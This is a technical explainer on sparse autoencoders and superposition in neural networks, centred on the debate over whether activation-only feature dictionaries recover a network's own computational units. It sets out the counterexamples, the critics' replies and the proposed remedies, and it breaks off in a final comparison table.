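# When a learned feature dictionary does not match a neural network's own units: does it doom activation-space interpretability?

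## Activations, feature dictionaries and a network's own units

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. The network's procedure comes from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the weights do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing a role for each part, and testing the proposal. The dispute over feature dictionaries concerns the first step. A poor choice of parts can undermine the other two steps, because accurate descriptions of individual parts may still not explain how the network works as a whole.

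Each layer of a network receives a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes on a new list, called the layer's activations. A language model produces one such list per layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word). A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space, and most of the field's reasoning uses this geometric picture. A property of the input, such as being in French, may correspond to a direction in the space, so that the activation lies further along that direction when the property is more strongly present. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions. Sharkey and colleagues report decent support for the weak version, that some concepts work this way, and counterexamples in some models to the strong version, that all of them do.

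### Neurons and superposition

Neurons, the individual entries in the list, are the obvious parts to study. Some respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle in an image, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) requires the neuron to be strongly active for two distinct concepts and adds a causal condition, that changing its activation must affect the behaviour that goes with each.

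The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to pass five features of unequal importance through a layer with two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

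*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), shows why rarity matters with an even smaller example. Two on/off features share a single number, to which the first contributes +1 and the second −1. The sign shows which feature is on when only one is, but when both are on they cancel to 0, as if neither were. If each is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the other, this collision happens only once in 10,000 inputs, so two features fit where there was room for one, with few errors. Decoding them requires a nonlinear step, typically a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A purely linear readout never recovers more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

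An *n*-dimensional space has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A wide layer can therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions, with a little interference between them.

Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features each align with one neuron, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons polysemantic, even though the feature directions do not overlap. Whether the cause is rotation or superposition, the neurons are the wrong axes to read. If it is superposition, there are also too few neurons, so the researcher has to use data to learn more directions than the layer has dimensions.

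### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for learning a feature dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the recorded activations of a larger one. It rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. This set is the dictionary, and each direction in it is a latent. Many authors call latents "features", but "latent" is safer because researchers dispute whether a latent corresponds to any feature of the larger network.

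Write **x** for the activation. The encoder computes one number per latent, a weighted sum of the entries of **x** plus a constant, and passes it through a ReLU:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

For most latents the result is zero, and they are off. The decoder then multiplies each latent's direction **d**ᵢ by its activation strength and adds everything up, together with a fixed offset **b**:

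$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder directions together so as to make this loss small, on average over a very large number of activations (8 billion in the study by Bricken and colleagues):

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by the constant λ. The directions all have length 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

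In a small example with invented numbers, an activation has two entries, **x** = (2.7, 0.8), and a dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). The offset **b** is zero.

| Latent | Encoder sum | After ReLU | Contribution to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 2.7 − 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 2.0 | 2.0 | (2.0, 0) |
| 2 | 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.0 | 1.0 | (0.6, 0.8) |
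| 3 | −0.6 × 2.7 + 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.98 | 0 | nothing |

The two active latents add up to (2.6, 0.8). The reconstruction misses by 0.1 in the first entry, for a squared error of 0.01. With λ = 0.2 the penalty is 0.2 × (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.6, so the loss is 0.61. The same two latents could reconstruct the activation exactly with strengths of 2.1 and 1.0, but the loss would be 0.62, which is why this kind of training tolerates small errors. A dictionary with a single direction pointing at (2.7, 0.8) would also reconstruct it exactly, with a loss of about 0.56. On this input, the loss is therefore lower with one specific latent than with two general ones, and the formula does not include which of the two descriptions matches the later layers.

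The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on an input (two are active in the example). A lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. Some later designs control L0 more directly. For instance, a TopK autoencoder lets the researcher choose L0 by keeping a fixed number of the largest latents and setting the others to zero.

The encoder is deliberately weak. More powerful algorithms for sparse decomposition exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features that the network itself cannot extract from its activations. The encoder instead uses one weighted sum and a ReLU, which resembles what an ordinary layer does. This argument is sensible, but almost nothing else in the method depends on what the network could do with its activations. Shi and colleagues note that later researchers who adopted the argument did not test it.

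The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on its activations. To see how much a dictionary missed, they replaced the real activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Their main dictionary, with 4,096 latents, preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, and one with 131,072 preserved 94.5%.

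Enlarging a dictionary can fill gaps, but it can also replace one broad latent with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In the dictionaries trained by Bricken and colleagues, the one with 512 latents had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text characters. The one with 4,096 had three, one mostly for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary ASCII text. The one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of true features, which a small dictionary summarises coarsely. Feature splitting does not settle whether they are right, because a larger dictionary has more room for narrow latents whether or not the network draws the same distinctions.

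### Testing what a latent does

Researchers can guess what a latent represents by looking at the inputs on which it is active. To find out whether it matters to the network, they have to intervene on it or estimate its effects. A latent for Arabic script from the same one-layer model illustrates the common methods. Its meaning was easy to guess because Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which it was active, but only 0.13% of the training tokens.

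Ablation means removing or scaling down part of a network to see whether its behaviour changes. Bricken and colleagues subtracted the latent's contribution from the activations and ran the rest of the model. In the examples they show, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters but better at predicting a full stop, which other scripts also use.

Steering instead adds a direction to the activations. The researchers prompted the model with the numbers from one to ten, held the Arabic latent at its highest observed value, and sampled a continuation. The sampled text fitted their interpretation of the latent.

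Attribution estimates how much one feature contributed to a later feature or to the output. In a one-layer model, this takes little more than multiplying the latent's direction by the weights that follow, which shows which output tokens the latent makes more likely. For the Arabic latent, these were mostly Arabic characters and the fragments that encode them. Deeper networks have nonlinear layers between the latent and what it affects, so researchers commonly use gradients, which measure how much a later quantity would change if the latent changed slightly. This takes much less computation than rerunning the network once per latent, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that it is a first-order approximation and is sometimes inaccurate.

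Passing such tests is evidence that a latent is involved in the computation, but weaker evidence that it is one of the parts the computation is built from. Ablating or adding a direction also affects anything that overlaps with it, so a latent that only lies close to a direction the network uses, or that combines two such directions, can produce the effect its label predicts. Shi and colleagues accordingly rank a successful intervention one step below mechanistic faithfulness, which requires an account to predict internal and behavioural changes that were not used to fit it.

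### Two things "feature" can mean

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and dictionary elements among the things researchers call features, and attributes the loose usage to a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Any of these could be a feature of the activations or a feature of the model, and this distinction matters most for sparse autoencoders. Features of the activations describe the activations' statistical structure, whether or not the network uses it. Features of the model, or the network's own units, are the features that organise its computation, if such features exist.

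A feature dictionary can differ from the network's own units because activations, as Bricken and colleagues put it, reflect both the data and the way the network transforms the data. A correlation in the training text can survive several layers and show up as a pattern in the activations even if no later layer uses it. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trains on the activations alone, so its loss doesn't depend on whether later layers use a pattern. Other methods take more of the network into account, including transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation, and parameter decomposition, which splits the weights.

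Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, who both worked on the review by Sharkey and colleagues, have proposed a way to make each notion concrete. They would identify features of the activations by finding the decomposition of each layer that describes its activations in the fewest bits. They would identify the network's own units by finding the decomposition that gives the whole network the simplest causal graph. Each feature at each layer is a node in this graph, and an edge runs from an earlier node to a later one if the first helps compute the second. The best decomposition gives the graph the fewest edges and the most structure, ideally with separate modules for circuits that do different jobs.

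Chughtai and Bushnaq offer both as attempts at a definition. Neither is a procedure that anyone can run on a large model, but they help clarify what is at issue. The first needs only a collection of activations from each layer, while the second cannot be stated without the rest of the network. The two need not agree, and Chughtai and Bushnaq give four small cases in which they disagree.

Whether large networks have units of their own is an open question. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the idea that networks consist fundamentally of features as a core working assumption of the field, though not a universal one. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and tentatively chose a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether features are real parts of a network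 or a convenient description after the fact, but they found similar features in two separately trained models and took this as a sign that features exist in some sense beyond a single model. Others doubt that a network's units are single directions. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) presents evidence that some of the units driving behaviour are products of two vectors, one for an item and one for the role it fills. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats the field's methods as descriptions of the same computation at different scales, and calls SAE features underdetermined as mechanisms.

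This mismatch has led to three views. Chughtai and Bushnaq hold that decomposing each layer's activations in isolation will probably yield features of the activations instead of the network's own units, and that this is a fundamental problem. Some of their critics answer that a dictionary that captures the right concepts but groups them differently is still useful, and that later computation can show how the network groups them. A third view is that no single division is the right one and the choice depends on the task. It draws on the doubts that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) raise in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* about any unique and complete list of atomic features.

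## The case that activations alone give the wrong units

Chughtai and Bushnaq published their argument in January 2025 in a post titled *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, which they wrote at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They dispute that training for reconstruction and sparsity together yields directions that line up with the network's true features, a premise that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls fundamental to the method. They object that both goals concern only the activations, not what the network does with them.

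Chughtai and Bushnaq use "activation space interpretability" in a narrow sense, to mean attempts to understand a network by explaining the inputs and outputs of its layers in isolation. This includes sparse autoencoders (SAEs), reading individual neurons, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Their post mostly discusses SAEs, but they expect some form of the same trouble for basically any method that splits up activations one layer at a time.

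Chughtai and Bushnaq's definition of activation-space interpretability excludes methods that bring in more of the network, such as transcoders, end-to-end SAEs (whose training takes account of the network's final output), and versions of PCA that combine activations with gradients. This is easy to miss, and one critic noticed only after writing a long reply that the term covered a single layer's activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq think a good decomposition very likely needs the kind of information the excluded methods use, but they don't claim that these methods work.

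### A curve the network ignores

The first counterexample is a small network that computes a function of two numbers, *x* and *y*. In the data, every pair (*x*, *y*) falls on a complicated curve, but the network doesn't use this relationship in any of its computations and treats *x* and *y* as independent.

The curve is still there in the activations, perhaps stretched or bent by the first layer's weights. A researcher who plots the activations will see it and may well conclude that the network has learned it. An SAE can lower its loss by learning latents for parts of the curve. These latents would describe the data accurately, but they would not be units of the network's computation.

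Real training data contains far more such relationships than a finite network can learn to use, and many of the unused ones will remain in its activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq conclude that fully understanding a network's activations could be substantially harder than fully understanding the network.

They add in a footnote that, in their experience, an SAE's latents depend heavily on the dataset used to train it. This is awkward for anyone who wants to describe the network itself, because the network's weights stay the same whatever text it processes.

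### A curve cut in the wrong places

In the second counterexample, the network does use the curve, which now runs through a ten-dimensional activation space, but divides it differently than the SAE does. An SAE can approximate points on the curve well by covering it with short segments and giving each segment a latent, even though the points are not really combinations of separate, occasionally active features. A dictionary of 500 latents might do this with only a few active at a time. Suppose the network's later layers use 100 directions, which are also sparsely active. These directions are coarser than the 500 latents on most of the curve, but may be much finer on a few crucial stretches.

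Changing the dictionary's size would not fix this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network uses 80 of its 100 directions for one twentieth of the curve, while the SAE spreads its 500 latents evenly along the curve. The dictionary then has 25 latents for the part where the network has 80 directions, and 475 for the rest, where the network has 20. It is too coarse in the first part and too fine in the rest, so a larger or smaller dictionary with the same even spacing would still be wrong somewhere.

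The SAE's training loss depends only on how often inputs land on each part of the curve and how well the latents describe those inputs, so training does not push the SAE to space its latents the way the network spaces its directions. Some latents may end up close to the network's directions, but Chughtai and Bushnaq see no reason to expect that most will. The researcher would probably need a good deal of extra work even to discover that the activations lay on a curve.

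Part of this example also occurs in a real model. SAEs trained on the activations that enter the first layer of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, learn a set of latents that divide a curve encoding each token's position in the text. Chughtai and Bushnaq call this an easy case because the curve is low-dimensional and its meaning is easy to guess. The result is evidence that SAEs cut curves into segments, but not that GPT-2 divides this curve any differently.

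### Red squares and blue circles

The third counterexample has become the standard illustration of the mismatch. A layer represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Later layers read colour and shape separately, so the network's own units are red, blue, square and circle. These units make up the product representation, whereas the composed representation has one feature for each combination of colour and shape.

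The composed and product dictionaries each need four latents, so neither has an advantage in size. But a red square activates one latent in the composed dictionary (red square) and two in the product dictionary (red and square), so an SAE trained for sparsity will learn the four colour-shape combinations. Chughtai and Bushnaq doubt that adjusting the sparsity penalty would help, because the composed dictionary is sparser and also gives a shorter description of the data.

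One could design an SAE that favours separate properties, but they regard this as cheating because the researcher would have to know in advance that later layers read the properties separately. The researcher would also have to know to look for this two-by-two pattern among all the unrelated features in a real layer.

The example does not mean that SAEs always find combinations. When a reader raised this, Bushnaq gave a case where separate features need fewer active latents. Suppose two groups each have *k* features active on a given input. A dictionary of separate features then has 2*k* active latents. A dictionary of combinations has one active latent for each pair of active features across the two groups, or *k* × *k* in total, which is more than 2*k* when *k* is above 2.

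| Features active in each group | Active combinations (*k* × *k*) | Active separate features (2*k*) | Sparser dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | combinations |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | neither |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | separate features |

The last row shows Bushnaq's case, where each group has nine features, three of them active on average. Representing the combinations takes 81 latents, with nine active on average if the groups vary independently, while representing the features separately takes 18 latents, with six active on average. He expects a well-tuned SAE to learn the separate features in this case.

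The table compares L0, but the standard SAE loss penalises the sum of the latents' strengths, which can reverse the result. Suppose that exactly three features are active in each group, each with strength 1, and that all the feature directions are perpendicular. The strengths of the six separate latents add up to 6. Nine combination latents, each pointing midway between its two features, can reconstruct the same activation with a strength of about 0.47 each, or about 4.24 in total. The combinations therefore have the lower penalty, even though more latents are active. For *k* = 1, the sums are about 1.41 for the combination and 2 for the separate features, so the combination is sparser by both measures. The dictionary an SAE learns can therefore depend on how its designer measures sparsity, as well as on the data.

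Bushnaq's main point holds whichever measure is used. Even where separate features give the sparser dictionary, the network might be using the 81 combinations, perhaps because they are more convenient for later computations. An SAE that learned the 18 separate features would then be wrong in the opposite direction. The representation with the lowest L0 need not be the one the network uses, and training an SAE on one layer cannot show whether it is.

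Another reader objected that one can see from the activations, without consulting later layers, that the space of coloured shapes splits into a colour part and a shape part. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that this is possible in principle. But finding this split does not show that it is the right way to divide the activations, since the later layers may not use it.

### The network that draws animals

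Bushnaq had made a similar argument earlier, with an imagined network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers compute what the user wants and summarise it in fifty variables, such as furriness, size and length of tail. The next thirty layers draw the picture using only these variables, so when someone asks for a giraffe, nothing in those layers treats "giraffe" as a unit.

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on the drawing layers' activations, using requests for far more than fifty kinds of animal. Bushnaq guesses that the latents would correspond to kinds of animal, such as giraffe and elephant. A larger dictionary would add narrower ones, such as fat giraffe. The researcher might then conclude that the network was keeping track of a huge number of animals in very little space, when it was using only fifty numbers.

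The two descriptions lead to different predictions. If someone sets the fifty variables to suitable values by hand, the network will draw a unicorn, even if the training data had no unicorns and the first thirty layers cannot produce those values. A description built from a list of known animals gives no reason to expect this. It also does little to explain how the network draws, since the drawing layers operate on the fifty variables.

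Bushnaq thought the problem was general. A program that has to handle a huge number of situations should summarise them in a few variables that can take any combination of values, as temperature and volume do for a gas. Such variables are often all active at once, whereas a sparsity penalty favours latents that are rarely active together. On this view, sparse training tends to select against the kind of variable a network would use to generalise well.

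A reader replied that a language model differs because it performs an enormous number of tasks, but only roughly one at a time. Each task may have its own fifty variables, which are all in use together during that task but idle during others, so they are sparse over the whole dataset. The dictionary also has limited room. In a hypothetical example, a dictionary of 100,000 latents could hold 50 general latents for each of 1,000 tasks, but not 1,000 specific ones for each. An SAE might therefore learn the general variables. The reader conceded that with a single task and a large dictionary, the SAE would go wrong as Bushnaq described.

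This is a good reply, but it makes the outcome depend on the size of the dictionary relative to the number of tasks, and nobody knows that number for a real model. It also implies that the protection weakens as researchers train larger dictionaries to improve reconstruction.

### Neurons that compute one function together

The last counterexample is a layer that has to square a number *x*. A single ReLU neuron can't do this, but a weighted sum of ten can approximate the curve with straight segments, because each neuron adds a bend at a different point. The layer's activation space then has ten dimensions, but the next step uses only the direction given by the output weights, not the nine directions perpendicular to it.

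A version with three neurons is small enough to check by hand. The neurons compute ReLU(*x*), ReLU(*x* − 1) and ReLU(*x* − 2), and the output weights are 1, 2 and 2.

| *x* | Activations of the three neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 |

The output depends only on the activations' component along (1, 2, 2). Changing the last activation from (3, 2, 1) to (5, 1, 1) leaves the output at 9, because the change is perpendicular to that direction. The activations alone don't identify this direction. PCA on these four points gives a main direction of roughly (1, 0.74, 0.33), about 36 degrees away. If the output weights were 1, 0 and 0, the activations would be the same, but the network would compute *x* instead of its square.

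Chughtai and Bushnaq said the experiment would be easy to run, and readers ran it. One found two dominant principal components and suspected that they reflected the two patterns ReLU neurons produce, one for positive inputs and one for negative. The gradient of the output with respect to the activations does give the right direction, since it is always a multiple of the output weights. But gradients contain information about what comes after the layer, which Chughtai and Bushnaq say is missing from activations alone.

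With a single function, a researcher could look at the output weights. The post therefore extends the example to a layer with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions at once. Each function uses ten neurons, so each neuron serves twenty functions on average. The layer writes its results into the 10,000-dimensional residual stream, the running list of numbers that successive layers read and add to. This can work because each function's input is rarely active, so few functions are in use at the same time.

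Every function now occupies its own ten-dimensional region of the activation space, and these regions have to overlap. Perhaps only one direction in each region matters to the rest of the network. The others are by-products of computing it. Chughtai and Bushnaq expect an SAE to split the regions into many directions that almost surely miss the important ones. Inspecting the output weights no longer easily reveals the important directions, because the weights mix 80,000 results together in 10,000 dimensions.

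The researcher might not notice the mistake. Each mistaken direction would still lie roughly within the region of a particular function, so the inputs that activate it most strongly would tend to concern the same subtask. Its label would look plausible, if slightly off. The problem would become apparent only when the researcher traced how these latents affect the next layer and found a tangle of connections.

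Chughtai and Bushnaq note that a true-or-false logical condition would illustrate the point as well as squaring a number does. Whenever a network needs several neurons to compute one thing, its activations will almost inevitably contain extra structure that later layers do not use.

### What the examples prove

All of these examples rest on one argument. Two networks could be identical up to a layer that represents coloured shapes, but differ after it. In one network, the later layers read colour and shape separately, while in the other they respond to particular combinations, so that one neuron is active only for red squares and another only for blue circles. Because the two networks have the same activations at the shared layer on every input, any method that uses only those activations will return the same dictionary for both, and that dictionary can match the units of at most one.

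This is a proof, and neither more data nor a better SAE would get around it. The activations do not determine the network's own units, because they are compatible with more than one set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes a related limit. If two true features always occur together in the recorded activations, no method that learns from reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. In the simplest case, their strengths rise and fall together, so only their sum appears in the data, even if later layers would treat them differently on other inputs.

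The proof does not show how often activation-only methods go wrong on trained networks. Its two networks can differ arbitrarily after the shared layer, whereas training adjusts a network's earlier and later layers together. The way a trained network arranges its activations may therefore hold clues to how it uses them. One of Bushnaq's readers argued similarly that training a language model to predict text favors learning almost any correlation that helps prediction, so most of the clusters in its activations may be there because the model has formed the corresponding concepts. If so, dictionaries could often be right, though this would not be guaranteed.

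The examples also don't settle how serious a mismatch would be. A reader of the 2025 post laid out several possible conclusions. The mildest is that sensible assumptions such as sparsity are mostly enough, and researchers need to look at later layers only in awkward cases. A stronger conclusion is that many incompatible decompositions are plausible, and only the way later layers use the activations can show which is right. Even then, the decompositions might be simple rearrangements of each other, so finding any of them would be progress. The most pessimistic conclusion is that decomposing a layer in isolation is misleading.

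The examples are consistent with all of these. The reader thought the post was suggestive but contained no conclusive argument. Its authors agreed and said this was why the title didn't say "is doomed". The reader also wanted to see tests on small, completely reverse-engineered networks, where researchers could decompose one layer at a time and compare the result with the known answer.

Sharkey and colleagues cite the post, but the two reports share authors, so the citation is not independent support. Some critics accept the examples but say the mismatch has benefits as well as drawbacks, because a breakdown that differs from the network's own units can also be useful.

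The argument does establish that a match between the dictionary and the network's own units needs some further explanation. A dictionary can have good reconstruction, high sparsity and plausible labels and still divide the activations in the wrong way. Chughtai and Bushnaq think this matters even for modest goals such as monitoring, because latents without a clean causal relationship to the network's computation could mislead whoever relies on them.

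### Three ways to supply the missing information

If the problem is too little information about the network, the natural remedy is to supply more. Chughtai and Bushnaq propose three ways to do so.

The first is to guess the right form for the decomposition in advance, from a better understanding of how networks structure their computations. Researchers already make such guesses, whether or not they intend to. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each SAE design imposes its own assumptions about how a network encodes concepts, which may bias it towards some kinds of concept. It is hard to find out which assumptions are right, because the field's main plan for learning how networks are structured is to decompose their activations well and study the results. Chughtai and Bushnaq point out that this plan may be circular.

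The second is to use activations or gradients from more than one layer, and look for features that make the network as a whole simpler. For instance, a researcher could decompose several layers at once and penalise connections between features in different layers. Chughtai and Bushnaq place transcoders and end-to-end SAEs in this group. They also include crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers, and attribution dictionary learning, which accounts for the features' estimated effects.

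Using more layers does not always help, however. A reader imagined a network that only rotates the two-dimensional space containing the unused curve from the first counterexample. The curve is present before and after the rotation, so a transcoder could learn latents for its segments and correctly predict the rotated segments from the originals, even though the network makes no use of the curve. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed, and doubt that the basic version of any public method deals with all their counterexamples. They still regard these methods as a step in the right direction, since the methods use more of the network's structure.

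The third proposal is to use the weights, either alongside the activations or instead of them. The weights contain the network's entire functional structure, so in principle one could split them directly into simple circuits without first decomposing activations into features. The features would then follow from what each circuit reads and writes. The main obstacle is that a network has far more weights than it has activations at any one layer.

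Apollo Research was already working on this when the post appeared, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) lists five works from 2025 and 2026 that learn sparse components of the weights. Other researchers use both activations and weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) keeps the latents of an ordinary SAE but interprets them through the parts of the network they read from and write to, arguing that the texts that activate a latent reveal only correlations. *Weights Read and Write Features* instead learns activation features and weight components together, so that each component is described by the features it reads or writes.

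## The case that a different breakdown is tolerable or useful

In a detailed reply to Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a commenter admired the post but thought several of its points were too weak to support the title. The commenter accepted the first counterexample, in which the activations contain a curve that the network ignores, but disagreed mainly with the second and third. In the second, a dictionary cuts a curve in different places than the network does. In the third, it learns "red square" where the network uses "red" and "square". The commenter thought that in both cases the researcher has found the right underlying features but has broken them down differently.

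### The right features in different groups

The commenter called this mismatch a "double edged sword". It would be nice to know which level of abstraction the network uses, but analysing the same computation at other levels is also useful. A dictionary that differs from the network's own units allows this, so the commenter thought one could just as easily see the mismatch as a good thing.

The commenter gave no example, but suppose a network detects forged passports by combining separate features for the paper, the ink and the typeface. A border officer who wants to know when the network has detected a forgery would rather have one latent for forged passports, while an engineer who wants to know why the network misses some forgeries would need the separate features.

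The phrase "right features, broken down differently" fits the coloured shapes better than it fits the curve. As long as squares and circles are the only shapes, "red" covers exactly the same cases as "red square" and "red circle" together, so a researcher can convert one dictionary into the other by merging latents. But merging can only make a dictionary coarser. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine that on a few crucial stretches of the curve the network's directions are finer than the latents, so a researcher would have to split latents there. The latents' strengths might contain enough information to do this, but their labels would not show where to split them.

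### The neurons contain the same information

Bushnaq's main objection was that most of the commenter's points apply equally to the network's neurons. The neurons' values are the activations, so they describe a layer perfectly, whereas an SAE always leaves some reconstruction error. Any feature that corresponds to a direction is also a weighted combination of neurons, so one could say that the neurons, too, give researchers the right features broken down differently. Researchers turned to dictionaries because individual neurons are hard to interpret, and a defence that applies equally to neurons gives no reason to prefer dictionaries.

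The commenter thought this was a fair point, but replied that most of the value of SAEs comes from giving people something they can read. Knowing that a network represents "red" and "square" is useful, even if a researcher's only latent for them is "red square". Working out which concepts are present by inspecting neurons is much harder. The commenter said it would already be amazing to know which human concepts a network represents, even without knowing exactly how it structures them.

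This answer deals with the objection, but the case for a dictionary now depends on whether people can interpret its latents, and the commenter was sceptical that they can.

Latents may also differ from neurons in how many are needed to make up one of the network's own units. Another reader of the post suggested that the possible decompositions of a layer are mostly simple rearrangements of each other, in which case each element of one combines only a few elements of another. For example, "red" combines two of the four colour-shape latents, but in a layer with 512 neurons the same direction might have a sizeable weight on all 512. If the network's own units usually combine only a few latents, even a mismatched dictionary brings a researcher much closer to them than the neurons do. Bushnaq's objection does not rule this out, but nobody in the exchange gave evidence for it.

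Another commenter gave a separate reason to value readable labels, based on safety. A researcher who knows everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B still can't judge whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are, because the same weights could be safe on one kind of input and unsafe on another. On this argument, even a perfect account of a network's structure needs some link to the data, and activations provide one.

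Someone who mostly agreed with the commenter warned against treating latents as basic parts. They suggested using an SAE to find a latent that seems to belong to a general category, then doing the real work of finding out what structure in the network produces that category. This gives dictionaries a smaller role than the commenter does, but one that doesn't require them to match the network's own units.

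### Recovering the network's units from later layers

The commenter also argued that when a dictionary groups features differently from the network, researchers may be able to work out the network's grouping from its downstream computation. The same approach would help with the other counterexamples. End-to-end SAEs and attribution dictionary learning could filter out patterns that the network never uses. In the layer that squares a number, five or ten latents might be active where one would be enough, but they would be active on the right inputs. A transcoder could still find the squared value in the layer's computation.

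Bushnaq agreed that this could work in theory, but said it could work for neurons too, because taking the later layers into account in the right way would produce a completely new set of directions. He saw working out the network's features from its downstream computation as the whole job of a decomposition, so a researcher who has to do this to find the features has more or less conceded that decomposing activations in isolation doesn't work. He thought a basic transcoder could probably handle the squaring example, but with difficulty, because it would have to combine many latents.

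The commenter replied that the SAE would still have solved much of the problem. Removing unused patterns might only require adjusting the dictionary, and correcting the grouping would mean finding a somewhat differently arranged set of directions for the same human concepts.

Bushnaq is right that this concedes his main claim. If researchers need the later layers to choose between groupings, the activations alone were not enough. But decomposing the activations first may still be useful. Another reader of the post described this as the first step of the field's main strategy, followed by combining the results from different layers into circuits. Along the way, researchers may have to merge some latents, alter others, and discard the ones that only describe the dataset. The strategy is a bet that the first step does a large part of the work, and the concession doesn't settle how much is left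 afterwards.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* gives a reason to doubt that regrouping would always lead to one correct dictionary. Its example is a hypothetical language model with 1,000 features for animals, such as elephant and parrot, in a 50-dimensional part of its activation space. Fifty directions in that space correspond to attributes such as furriness and size, so each animal is also a particular setting of the attributes. Unlike the network that draws animals using only their attributes, this model uses both kinds of feature. Some of its circuits look up facts about elephants, while others read an attribute directly, for instance to infer that a furry animal in the room may be a problem for people with allergies.

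A dictionary of animals makes the elephant circuits easy to follow, but a circuit that reads size then has connections to all 1,000 animals. A dictionary of attributes makes the size circuit simple and connects each elephant circuit to fifty attributes. Putting both sets in one dictionary does not help, because each set already adds up to the whole activation. If *c*ᵢ and **f**ᵢ are the strengths and directions of the animal features, and *c*′ⱼ and **f**′ⱼ those of the attributes, then

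$$\sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i + \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j\,\mathbf{f}'_j = 2\mathbf{a}$$

where **a** is the activation. Halving every strength corrects the total. But a circuit that reads the elephant direction then gets about half its input from the elephant latent and the other half from the fifty attributes, so every circuit looks like a mess.

Some readers objected that if an elephant is only a sum of attributes, the model has no real elephant feature. Bushnaq answered that the problem should remain even if the animals occupied 100 dimensions, with 50 for the attributes and 50 in which each animal had a random direction.

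This is a thought experiment, though Bushnaq guesses that language models often work this way, since they contain many circuits and there is little reason to expect these to share a dictionary. The example partly supports the commenter, because each breakdown makes some of the circuits easier to understand. But it also implies that no single dictionary would match the network, however its latents were regrouped. Bushnaq suggests splitting the weights into circuits first, which in his example would reveal both the animals and the attributes.

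### Translating the network's concepts

The commenter's boldest argument was that it does not matter whether a network uses "red square" or "red" and "square", because the network does not work with human concepts. It has something like its own language, which the researcher has to translate. If red squares and red circles are the only red things, their combined attribution to a later feature should equal the attribution of "red". The dictionary that gives the simplest attribution graph may be more convenient, but the commenter saw no real sense in which the other dictionary misrepresents the network.

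It is plausible that a different breakdown is tolerable as long as the inputs stay the same, but the dictionary's features and the network's own units can lead to different predictions about new inputs. Suppose *red*, *square* and *circle* each have the value 1 when present and 0 when absent. One network's next layer reads *red* directly. Another network adds up two neurons, ReLU(*red* + *square* − 1) and ReLU(*red* + *circle* − 1). Both networks get 1 for a red square or a red circle, but for a red shape that is neither, the first gets 1 and the second gets 0.

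| Object | Network that reads *red* | Network that reads combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
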